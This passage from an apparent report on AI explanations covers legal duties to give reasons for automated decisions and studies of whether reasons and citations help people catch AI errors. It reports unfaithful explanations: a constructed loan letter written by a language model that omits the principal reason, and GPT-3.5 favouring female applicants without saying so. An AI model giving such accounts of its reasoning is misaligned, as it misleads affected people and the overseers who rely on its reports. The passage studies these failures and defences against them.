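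Most of these requirements aren't in force yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems. For systems that are high-risk through Annex I, including medical devices, the duties apply from August 2, 2028. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) describes the Act's transparency duties that did start in August 2026. These cover matters such as products that talk to users and AI-generated images or text, but they don't require reasons for a decision.

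The Omnibus didn't amend Article 86, which is in a different chapter, so the general application date of August 2, 2026 still governs it. But the right it grants depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that classify systems this way don't apply until December 2027. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market before its high-risk rules start, unless their designs change significantly afterwards. Read literally, Article 86 therefore applies to almost nothing for now. A bank that installs a credit model in 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could stay outside the Act for years. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2, 2030 in any case, which matters for people who depend on benefits.

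### The GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

Europeans already have an older right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Article 15 lets people ask an organisation for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions about them that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The organisation normally has one month to respond.

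In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what that information must include. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. She asked how the agency had assessed her, and it gave her too little information to understand the assessment.

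The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because the explanation had to be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data about them would have changed the result. A family needs similar recourse when an agency turns it down for housing.

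The words "actually applied" make faithfulness part of the legal duty, because a clear account of some other procedure doesn't satisfy the request. The Court also provided a way to check this. If a company refuses to disclose something because it is a trade secret, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. An outsider may therefore see the real scoring method even when the customer can't, but only if somebody pursues a dispute.

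The largest gap comes from the requirement that the decision be solely automated. Ankolekar points out that in medicine, involving a clinician is meant to protect the patient but also weakens the patient's legal claim to an explanation. The Court narrowed this gap in an earlier credit case, *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21, 2023), by ruling that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. A medical decision would still not qualify if the doctor made up their own mind.

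Article 86 could help in such cases because it covers decisions made "on the basis of" a system's output, which can include decisions involving a person. Before the Act was adopted, AlgoSoc questioned what the new right would add if the GDPR already contained a right to explanation, but concluded that it could still be useful. The best reason to agree is probably that Article 86 covers decisions involving a person.

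### Refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, have required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. A lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either give its reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them within 60 days.

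The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. Under Regulation B, a lender can't say only that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored", even if the applicant won't see how they relate to creditworthiness. The lender doesn't need to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the commentary suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

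The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied this to AI in *Adverse Action Notification Requirements in Connection with Credit Decisions Based on Complex Algorithms* (2022). Lenders could not use a model too complex for them to give specific and accurate reasons for adverse decisions. Lenders who used a separate method to explain a model after the fact had to be able to validate the explanation's accuracy, which the bureau warned might be impossible for some models. In a second circular in 2023, the bureau told lenders not to pick the nearest reason from its sample form if that wasn't the real reason.

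The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice in May 2025, so anyone relying on either circular should first confirm that it still stands. Withdrawal would remove the bureau's explanation of how the rules apply to AI, but because the circulars only interpreted existing law, lenders would still have to give accurate reasons under Regulation B.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Who gets the explanation, and when | What it must cover | Must it give the real reasons? | Who checks that it is faithful? |
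|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's fourth criterion | The clinician, with the software and its recommendations | Data, method, test results, relevant facts about the patient | FDA asks for the key variables, but in nonbinding guidance | Nobody has to before use |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | The organisation using the system and its staff, before and during use | How to interpret, oversee and override the system | Not expressly | Nobody has to for individual explanations |
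| AI Act, Article 86 | The affected person, on request | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Not expressly | Nobody has to in advance |
| GDPR, Article 15 | The affected person, normally within a month of asking | The procedure and principles applied to their data | Yes | A regulator or court, if there is a dispute |
| Regulation B | The refused applicant, with the refusal or on request | The principal reasons | Yes | The lender is responsible; regulators and courts can check later |

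### A refused loan

A constructed example shows how these differences work out. A lender's model gives each applicant points for three factors and approves anyone with at least 90. One applicant scores 73. The table compares her points with the average for applicants who only just passed:

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt compared with income | 38 | 40 | 2 |
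| Time in current job | 10 | 28 | 18 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 24 | None |

A language model then writes the refusal letter: "Your monthly debt payments are 38% of your income, which is above the level we look for. Reducing your existing debts may help a future application." The explanation is grounded, because the 38% is correct and comes from her application. It is also specific and easy to believe. But it isn't faithful, because most of the points she lost were for her short time in the job, which the letter doesn't mention.

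If she clears all her debts and earns the maximum of 50 points for that factor, her score will be 50 + 10 + 25 = 85, and the lender will refuse her again. With the average 28 points for time in the job, she would have passed with a score of 38 + 28 + 25 = 91.

The letter breaches Regulation B because it leaves out the principal reason. The commentary accepts the table's comparison as a way to find that reason, so a regulator who had the points could establish the breach in a few minutes. The letter could properly list debt as a second reason, but not as the only one.

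If the lender were in the EU and the model's decision was final, the same letter would not adequately answer a GDPR request, because it doesn't describe the principles actually applied. If a loan officer genuinely reconsidered each case, the GDPR right might not apply. Article 86 of the AI Act would cover the officer's decision once the high-risk rules apply, and a court would probably find that the letter omits a main element of the decision. But the lender could point out that it disclosed the use of AI and gave a clear reason that is true of the applicant.

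The FDA's criteria don't apply to loans, but a similar explanation in medicine could meet the wording of the fourth criterion, since it would name a relevant variable, give the patient's value and compare it with a standard.

Nothing in the letter would make the applicant suspect any of this. She knows she has debts, so she is unlikely to complain, and the GDPR and Article 86 give her an explanation only if she asks. Most credit models are much more complicated than three rows of points. For those, a regulator would need the kinds of faithfulness tests researchers have applied to medical systems.

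### What the rules achieve

The best argument for these rules is that people can't challenge a decision without knowing the grounds for it. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, argues that obscure algorithms prevent people from contesting unfair or mistaken decisions and leave the companies that use these algorithms under too little scrutiny. If the letter had cited the applicant's time in her job, she could have corrected a wrong start date or reapplied a year later.

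Written reasons are useful even when false, because they commit the lender to a claim that somebody can test. Regulation B requires lenders to keep application records and the stated reasons for 25 months after notifying a consumer. An investigator could compare thousands of letters with the corresponding scores and find a pattern that no single applicant could see. The rules also affect which models lenders choose, since a lender that must give accurate reasons takes a legal risk by using a model it can't explain.

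The main objection is that regulators check under such rules whether an explanation is intelligible more than whether it is true. Ankolekar wants them to check whether patients can use an explanation as well as whether they were given one, perhaps by testing what patients understood after an appointment. This would be an improvement, but the refused applicant could pass such a test by repeating the lender's reason and would still be wrong about why it turned her down.

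The objection applies fully to FDA's fourth criterion and to Article 86 as written. It is weaker against Regulation B and the GDPR, which require the real reasons. Both are hard to enforce, because the people best placed to complain usually have no reason to doubt what the lender told them.

Regulators could reduce that problem by requiring lenders to test a sample of refusals. The lender would rescore each application twice, first improving the factors named in the letter and then improving only factors the letter left out. If the unnamed factors regularly change the score more than the named ones, the letters list the wrong reasons.

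## Do people catch more errors when they see reasons and citations?

Rule-makers who require software to show its reasons assume that readers will notice when the reasons are bad, and so does a hospital that picks a system because it cites its sources.

Average accuracy is a poor test of whether reasons and citations help people catch errors. Suppose a doctor working alone gets 70% of cases right and the software gets 90% right. If she copies every answer, her accuracy rises to 90% without her noticing any of the software's mistakes. To find out whether she notices them, researchers have to look at the cases where she and the software disagree.

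### Measuring reliance

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues. Each person answers a question alone, sees the advice, and then answers again.

relative AI reliance = times the person switched to correct advice ÷ times the person was wrong and the advice was right

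relative self-reliance = times the person kept a correct answer ÷ times the person was right and the advice was wrong

A reader who copies all the advice scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, while one who ignores it all scores the reverse. An ideal reader would score 100% on both. In the dialysis case, suppose the doctor first answers that creatinine can't settle the question, and the software then answers "yes" with an accurate citation to the KDIGO guideline. If she switches to "yes", she has over-relied on the software, and her relative self-reliance falls.

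### Forty-six doctors and a system that cites its sources

Chanda and colleagues built a system called CORA, which searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answers multiple-choice questions, and cites the passages it used. They recruited 46 doctors working in dermatology in 21 countries, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each doctor answered 16 questions in the same way:

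1. Choose an answer alone.
2. Read CORA's answer and the cited passages, in which software has highlighted the relevant sentences.
3. Rate whether each passage contains enough information to support CORA's answer.
4. Keep the original answer or change it.

The doctors gave 736 pairs of answers, first without CORA and then with it. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one doctor did worse with CORA. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

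| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to correct advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 110 of 171 (64.3%) |
| Kept a correct answer against wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

Overall, the doctors were about as good at accepting correct advice as at resisting wrong advice. But when they thought that a citation supported a wrong answer, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. When no citation seemed to support it, they did so in only 2 of 25. (These 17 reversals leave six of the 23 unaccounted for. The counts imply that in those six, the doctor abandoned a correct answer that CORA had also given.)

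The published counts also show how accurate the doctors were when CORA was right and when it was wrong:

CORA right (644 decisions): 473 correct before, 577 after, or 73% and 90%
CORA wrong (92 decisions): 48 correct before, 31 after, or 52% and 34%

When CORA was wrong, the doctors did worse after reading its answer and sources than they had alone. In 44 of those 92 decisions, the doctor had also started with a wrong answer, and none of these doctors used the cited passages to find the right one. CORA was right 87.5% of the time, so a doctor who copied every answer would on average have scored higher than the doctors who weighed the evidence.

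The doctors' ratings of the citations only weakly distinguished CORA's right answers from its wrong ones. Among the disagreements in the table, doctors judged at least one citation supportive in 71% of the cases where CORA was right and 48% of those where it was wrong. A passage can cover the right disease but lack the fact needed to answer the question, and Chanda and colleagues found that doctors didn't reliably notice this. An outdated guideline can fully support a wrong answer, so they go too far in claiming that no source could truly have supported one.

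### What the CORA study can't show

The most striking figure, 8 of 23, comes from very few decisions and has a 95% interval of 17% to 53%. The comparison figure, 23 of 25, has an interval of 79% to 100%, so the difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

It is also unclear whether the citations caused the doctors to change their minds. The researchers asked the doctors to rate whether the citations were supportive after seeing CORA's answer, instead of assigning supportive and unsupportive citations at random. A doctor who found the answer convincing may have rated the cited passage generously for that reason. A doctor who was unsure of her first answer may have been more willing both to accept the citation and to change her mind.

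No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the study can't show whether adding citations helped or hurt. The study also didn't ask any group to think again without help, which might have corrected some mistakes too.

The results could be better or worse in a clinic. The doctors in the study had to look at every source, with the important sentences highlighted, whereas a busy doctor might not open the sources at all. But she could see which guideline or textbook a passage came from, which the study concealed, and she could look elsewhere if she had doubts. The researchers also used only questions for which CORA classified the evidence it found as sufficient, fewer than half of the original collection.

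### Showing or hiding the reasons at random

Earlier findings were mixed. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), 116 clinicians diagnosed skin lesions first without AI, then with an AI's diagnosis, and then with both its diagnosis and its reasons. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis* (2025) found that explanations raised dermatologists' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless lesions) by 2.8 percentage points over AI without explanations. But Chanda and colleagues cite experiments in which heat maps made radiologists quicker to accept both right and wrong diagnoses, and in which citations made people trust an AI's answers more, even when the citations were random.

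To isolate the effect of reasons, researchers have to give everyone the same kind of advice but show the reasons only to some. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this with 257 medical students in China. Each student read 15 cases, spread 100 percentage points across five possible drugs, received advice from GPT-4o, and then revised the percentages. The advice was right 73.4% of the time, while the students had averaged 61.7% on similar questions beforehand.

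Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. The net effect was positive because the advice was usually right:

0.734 × 6.3 − 0.266 × 4.9 = 3.3 points

So the explanations made students follow the advice more, whether or not it was correct. They also made students more certain of their answers when the AI was wrong (0.886 versus 0.840 without explanations, where 1 is complete certainty).

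One case shows why the errors were hard to spot. A 68-year-old man who has had a heart attack needs a drug for his blood fats, and the AI assigns a 70% probability to atorvastatin and 30% to fenofibrate. Its explanation repeats his laboratory results and describes what each drug does. A student can't tell from this whether the advice is right without already knowing when very high triglycerides should take priority over cholesterol.

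Half of the students saw percentages like these, and the rest saw a single recommendation. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 6.6 points among students who saw percentages and by 3.1 points among those who saw a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues suggest that a persuasive explanation resolves the doubt that the percentages raise.

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found a more lopsided result among 111 students who had not yet started their main hospital training. Solan (2026), in *Study*, reports that students scored 21% without explanations, 23% with correct ones and 9% with misleading ones. The misleading explanations often had true premises but a false conclusion. Correct and misleading explanations raised the students' confidence by about the same amount.

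A score of 21% is about what guessing would produce if each question had five options, so these students had almost no knowledge to check the explanations against. It is odd that correct explanations helped so little, since they should point to the answer. Every explanation in the misleading group was wrong, which is far worse than any system a hospital would buy. The result is therefore better evidence that beginners can't detect a bad argument than that explanations harm them overall.

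General training in AI doesn't seem to solve the problem. The trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* took place in Pakistan in 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour AI course diagnosed six fictitious patients, and about 70% chose to consult ChatGPT. Doctors whose version contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those whose version had none. Because both groups saw ChatGPT's suggestions, the trial shows the harm from bad advice but doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons given with it.

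### Skin diagnosis by doctors and by the public

Expertise might protect people better than a course on AI. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways to present an AI's diagnosis of a skin photograph: the diagnosis and the AI's confidence alone, a heat map of the important areas, similar images with the same diagnosis, and an explanation written by a language model. *Nature Medicine* published the study on August 4, 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

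GPT-4V wrote the written explanations to justify a diagnosis that a separate image model had made. These explanations had no direct connection to how that model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg warned about this arrangement.

In the larger experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of the photographs and wrong about two. Its help raised their average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change for each kind of display, in percentage points:

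| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but benign mole for a melanoma, and the explanation pointed out that one half of the mole didn't match the other. Asymmetry is a real warning sign for melanoma, so an untrained person had little reason to object. Among explanations that dermatologists had rated poor, people followed the written ones more than heat maps or similar images.

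The overall differences between the displays were not statistically significant, but the extra harm from written explanations when the AI was wrong was, though only modestly (p = 0.035).

In the other experiment, 153 primary care doctors had the much harder task of naming the disease in each photograph without a list of options. They could enter up to three diagnoses. The AI raised the accuracy of their first choice by 21.5 points. Doctors who saw only the AI's diagnosis and confidence improved most, by 25.8 points, and those who also saw a written explanation improved least, by 17.7 points. This difference could easily be due to chance.

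Xu and colleagues report that wrong advice had almost no effect on the doctors, and conclude that expertise made them resilient to it. Xu explains in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI's advice against it.

The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the doctors rarely had a correct diagnosis for wrong advice to change. Without help, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. Each doctor saw about 2.5 wrong predictions, or about 380 across the experiment. If the doctors could diagnose 11.5% of those photographs alone, wrong advice could have spoiled only about 44 correct answers, or 11 for each kind of display. Half of the doctors also saw the AI's suggestion before they gave any answer, so their unaided answers are unknown. CORA's dermatologists, who started from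 a much higher accuracy, did abandon correct answers.

Xu and colleagues gave the same task to 320 medical students and found somewhat more "deferential" participants among them than among the doctors. This supports the idea that expertise helps, but the label is ambiguous because it covers everyone who got no photograph right when the AI was wrong, including people who simply didn't recognise the disease.

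The same caution applies to the effect of timing. When the written explanation came before the doctors' own judgement, the share of deferential doctors rose by 19 points, more than for any other display. Written explanations had one clear advantage for doctors, whose confidence tracked their accuracy more closely (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI).

### Radiologists and longer explanations

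In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report the best result for explanations among experienced doctors. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI, and three other groups each saw GPT-4 output in a different format.

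| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over the control group |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no reasoning | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| A list of five possible diagnoses | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (not significant) |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points |

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning did 7.2 points better than those who saw one diagnosis with little or no reasoning (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors.

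Their own figures on wrong diagnoses don't show this. Radiologists followed 30.4% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses when it gave step-by-step reasoning. When it gave little or no reasoning, they followed 25.0% or 30.6%, depending on whether what it did write was accurate. They were no better at rejecting a wrong diagnosis when they could read the full argument for it. The reasoning may have helped by persuading them to accept correct diagnoses, which they did 91% to 94% of the time with it and 81% to 90% without it.

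Some of the gain may also come from GPT-4 being right about one more case in 20 when it wrote out its reasoning. The advantage held when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4 was right. It did not hold when they kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, where radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with little or none. They point out that this second check removes the cases where the format could matter most.

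The list of five diagnoses looks worse. When its first suggestion was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time. GPT-4 made its mistakes on different cases in each format, so some mistakes may have been more tempting than others. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that more options make people more critical. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop considering other diagnoses.

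### When the reader can check the argument

The clearest case of explanations helping people to catch errors comes from logic questions. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people ten questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI's answer to each. The researchers picked the questions so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. Groups of 20 people saw different kinds of support:

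| What people saw with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The language model's explanations helped people both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. People who read them also scored higher than the AI alone (60%), which CORA's doctors and the radiologists did not do. They still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

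The researchers got a different result with visual puzzles, in which people look at a grid of shapes and work out the missing one. People who saw explanations were no more accurate than people who saw only the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong, those who saw explanations found the right answer only 16.2% of the time, the lowest rate of the four groups with AI help, although the differences between the groups weren't quite statistically significant. In a smaller experiment, 27 people saw the AI's answer and then its explanation. The explanation raised their confidence but left their accuracy essentially unchanged, at 49.8% before and 48.8% after.

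Checking an explanation probably takes much less effort for the logic questions than for the visual puzzles. Everything needed to answer an LSAT question is in its text, so a reader can compare each step of the explanation with that text to find mistakes. For a visual puzzle, the reader has to match the explanation's descriptions of shapes to the picture and then still work out the pattern. Cohen and colleagues didn't vary how easy the explanations were to check, and they used different AI models for the two tasks, so this account is plausible but untested.

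It would also explain much of the medical evidence. The students choosing a drug had the patient's laboratory results, but to catch a mistake they needed medical knowledge that the explanation didn't supply. A made-up creatinine value, by contrast, is easy to catch by checking the chart.

### Law and public benefits

The LSAT participants weren't lawyers, and evidence from legal practice is scarce. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that no body of evidence supports the legal duties on AI use that it examines. The studies it reviews measure how often AI tools make mistakes, how well they verify citations, and whether law professors prefer AI answers to those of other professors. The professors generally did, but that study didn't check the answers against a known standard. None of these studies measures whether lawyers catch more of an AI tool's errors when they see citations.

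A survey suggests that lawyers may learn to check AI output after finding errors in it. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, asked 380 Indian law students how often they verified AI output. Those who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had never seen one. But students who check more will also find more fabrications, so the survey can't show which came first, and students may overstate how careful they are.

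A trial with caseworkers in Los Angeles tested a chatbot that answers questions about programmes such as Medicaid and food assistance. Nava, which built the chatbot, says it gives direct citations to sources that staff had approved in advance, and reports that 125 caseworkers took part. The researchers varied how often the suggestions were right, from about half the time to always. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that accuracy improved by an average of 40%, with the largest gains on the most difficult questions.

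This is good evidence that caseworkers benefit from accurate advice. It doesn't show that the citations help, since the comparison group saw no suggestions. An agency could cheaply test whether they do by showing half of its caseworkers the same suggestions without the citations.

### Who made fewer mistakes

Three of these experiments make it possible to compare an explanation with a bare answer separately for right and wrong advice. The table gives the difference that the explanation made to accuracy, in percentage points:

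| Readers and task | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students choosing a drug (Khanna and colleagues) | +6.3 | −4.9 |
| Lay people judging moles (Xu and colleagues) | +4.8 | −6.5 |
| People answering logic questions (Cohen and colleagues) | +26.7 | +20.0 |

Only the logic explanations helped people to catch errors. The medical explanations prevented some mistakes and caused others, so whether they reduced the total depended on how often the AI was right. If an explanation adds *g* points when the AI is right and costs *h* points when it is wrong, it reduces mistakes overall when

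share of advice that is right > *h* ÷ (*g* + *h*)

This gives a threshold of 44% for the medical students and 58% for the lay people. The systems they used were right 73% and 83% of the time, so both groups made fewer mistakes with explanations than with bare answers. If a mistake an explanation causes is twice as bad as one it prevents, the thresholds rise to 61% and 73%, which both systems still exceed. These figures are rough because they assume people would respond the same way to a less accurate system.

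The evidence that reasons reduce errors is weaker for experienced doctors. The radiologists may have gained from step-by-step reasoning, mostly by accepting good advice more often. The primary care doctors did no better with written explanations than with a bare diagnosis, and possibly worse. Neither group clearly caught more of the AI's mistakes because of the reasons. Khanna and colleagues found that explanations did the most harm when the AI was wrong and their most competent students were suitably unsure of themselves. Explanations lowered these students' performance by 12.4 points, though such subgroups are small.

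Explanations can also harm some groups of patients even when a system is accurate across the hospital as a whole. A kidney system might be right about 85% of all patients but only 30% of those on dialysis. If its users responded like the medical students, its explanations would reduce mistakes overall but increase them for dialysis patients.

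## Which designs tie the explanation to the decision?

Readers often fail to notice when a system's reasons are bad, so some researchers have tried to build systems whose stated reasons must be the ones that determine their decisions. Searching for better quotations, rewarding well-supported answers in training, and telling a model to abstain when evidence is missing may improve what an explanation cites, but these methods don't make the decision depend on the explanation. Training that rewards only correct answers can make citations worse.

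### Citing only from a fixed set of evidence

A developer can at least stop a system from citing things that don't exist. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, tried this with money-laundering alerts, which banks' monitoring software produces in large numbers and which mostly turn out to be harmless. Their system works like this:

1. Software collects a small set of evidence about the alert, such as transactions, the customer's profile, the bank's policies and similar past cases. Each item has an identifier.
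2. A language model recommends dismissing, monitoring or escalating the alert. It has to cite the identifiers behind its reasons and list any evidence that is missing or points the other way.
3. Software checks that every cited identifier is in the set and that amounts and dates match the evidence. If a check fails, the model receives a description of the error and tries again.
4. The system changes the alert or the evidence, and checks that the recommendation and the reasons change accordingly.

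Step 4 uses two kinds of counterfactual checks. Suppose a customer makes three cash deposits of $9,500 in a week, and the language model recommends escalation because he may be splitting up a large sum to stay under a $10,000 reporting threshold. In a decision check, the system edits the alert to remove this pattern, and a separate rules engine or scoring model checks whether the edit changes the outcome. The language model then reassesses the edited alert, and its new reasons have to fit the new facts. In an evidence check, the system removes the deposit records from the evidence. If the language model still cites them, its citation did not depend on the records.

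| System | Cited items that exist | Sentences supported by their citations | Responded properly when cited evidence disappeared | Escalated alerts that were suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 62% | 54% | 39% | 31% |
| With a fixed set of evidence | 96% | 83% | 57% | 49% |
| With counterfactual checks as well | 98% | 88% | 76% | 53% |

The jump from 62% to 96% is less impressive than it looks, because the model on its own had no retrieved evidence to cite. In the full system, 2% of citations were still invalid, which is odd because software can check an identifier against a list with certainty. Presumably the system sometimes ran out of attempts. The measure of support is also lenient, since a sentence passes if the cited item contains the names and figures the sentence mentions, even if the item doesn't back the claim.

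The results come from synthetic data. The main collection has 20,000 alerts generated by a statistical model fitted to confidential records from the bank Spar Nord. The researchers wrote the policy documents and generated the notes on past cases. They don't name the language models or give margins of error, so the small gains from the counterfactual checks in particular need confirmation on a real bank's alerts.

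Each check adds calls to the language model, which take time and money. Torres and colleagues suggest running the full process only on ambiguous or high-risk alerts, with one or two counterfactuals each.

Even the full system failed 24% of the evidence-removal tests. Some of those failures may be harmless, because another item in the set could contain the same fact. A more basic problem is that the model receives everything in the set but selects what to cite, so a customer's nationality could influence the recommendation without appearing in the reasons.

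### Removing what the explanation leaves out

Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, deal with that gap by changing the decision to fit the explanation. They illustrate their method with the nursing job for which GPT-3.5 preferred whichever applicant was a woman but never mentioned sex:

1. A helper model lists the facts in the question, such as the applicants' ages, sexes, characters and skills.
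2. The main model answers and explains its choice. The helper notes which facts the explanation credits, for example age and skills but not sex.
3. The helper rewrites the question without the uncredited facts, so it now describes two people of unstated sex.
4. The main model answers the rewritten question in a new conversation. The user sees only this second answer and its explanation.

If the helper works as intended, sex can't directly influence the final answer, because the model never receives that information. The method doesn't require access to the model's internals, and nobody has to guess the hidden influence in advance. It does require at least one extra answer from the main model, plus several calls to the helper.

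The researchers first tested it on questions containing a hint that had changed the model's answer. They measured the correlation between influence and mentions, adapted from *Walk the Talk?*. The correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B. Telling the models to ignore the user's opinion raised it to only 0.48 and 0.57, respectively.

A hint is easy to remove because deleting it leaves a complete, ordinary question. The second test used 100 questions designed to provoke social bias, in which the biasing fact is part of the story. The researchers also tried combining removal with a method that splits a question into parts and answers each separately.

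| Model | Correlation, untreated | Correlation with removal | Correlation with removal and splitting | Hidden influences before and after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 15, then 16 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 12, then 6 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 19, then 10 |

The uncertainty intervals overlap, so the gains are tentative. Deleting facts barely helped Qwen3.5-9B because its explanations were the least consistent. In 11.4% of comparisons, two of its explanations of the same question disagreed about whether a fact mattered, compared with 6.2% for Gemma. The helper therefore deleted different facts on each run, which introduced about as many hidden influences as it removed.

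Luo and colleagues acknowledge that removing facts doesn't stop the model from citing reasons it didn't use. They also treat facts as independent, but facts are often related. For example, deleting an applicant's sex achieves little if the model can infer it from a mention of maternity leave in her CV.

A bigger danger in medicine is that the fact missing from the explanation may be the one that should have decided the case. Removal would help the kidney patient whose decision was based on a billing code, because the helper would delete the code and leave the model with her creatinine. But for the dialysis patient, whose explanation also cited only creatinine, the helper would delete the record of dialysis. Without it, the model would get the case wrong again and have no chance to correct itself. The method seems best suited to decisions like hiring, where many of the facts that models leave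 out of their explanations shouldn't count anyway.

### Deriving the decision with a solver

Removal still leaves the decision itself to a language model. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, a system that matches patients to clinical trials and hands the decision to a solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. It works in five steps:

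1. **Translate the trial.** A language model breaks the entry criteria into the smallest conditions that someone could check, and records how they combine.
2. **Look up the patient.** A language model searches the record for each condition. If it finds a value, it marks the condition as observed. If it doesn't, a written policy may supply a default, and the condition is then imputed. Otherwise the condition is unresolved.
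3. **Decide.** The solver checks whether the criteria can all hold given the observed and imputed values. If they can, the patient is eligible.
4. **Find what would reverse the decision.** A second solver finds the smallest set of values that would have to change. The researchers call these the pivotal conditions.
5. **Explain.** A language model puts the result into words but can't alter the decision.

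Suppose a trial has two conditions:

eligible = (creatinine is at most 1.3 mg/dL) AND (the patient doesn't take ibuprofen)

| Creatinine | Ibuprofen | Decision | Smallest change that reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (observed) | Not taken (observed) | Ineligible | Creatinine falls to 1.3 or less |
| 1.4 (observed) | Taken (observed) | Ineligible | Creatinine falls to 1.3 or less, and she stops ibuprofen |
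| 1.2 (observed) | Not taken (imputed) | Eligible | Creatinine rises above 1.3, or she takes ibuprofen |
| No result (unresolved) | Not taken (observed) | Eligible if creatinine is at most 1.3 | Creatinine turns out to be above 1.3, or she takes ibuprofen |

A patient in the second row has two reasons for rejection, each sufficient on its own, like the family whose savings and home each barred it from public housing. The solver therefore has to name both reasons. When either of two changes would be enough to alter the decision, as in the last two rows, the solver reports only one.

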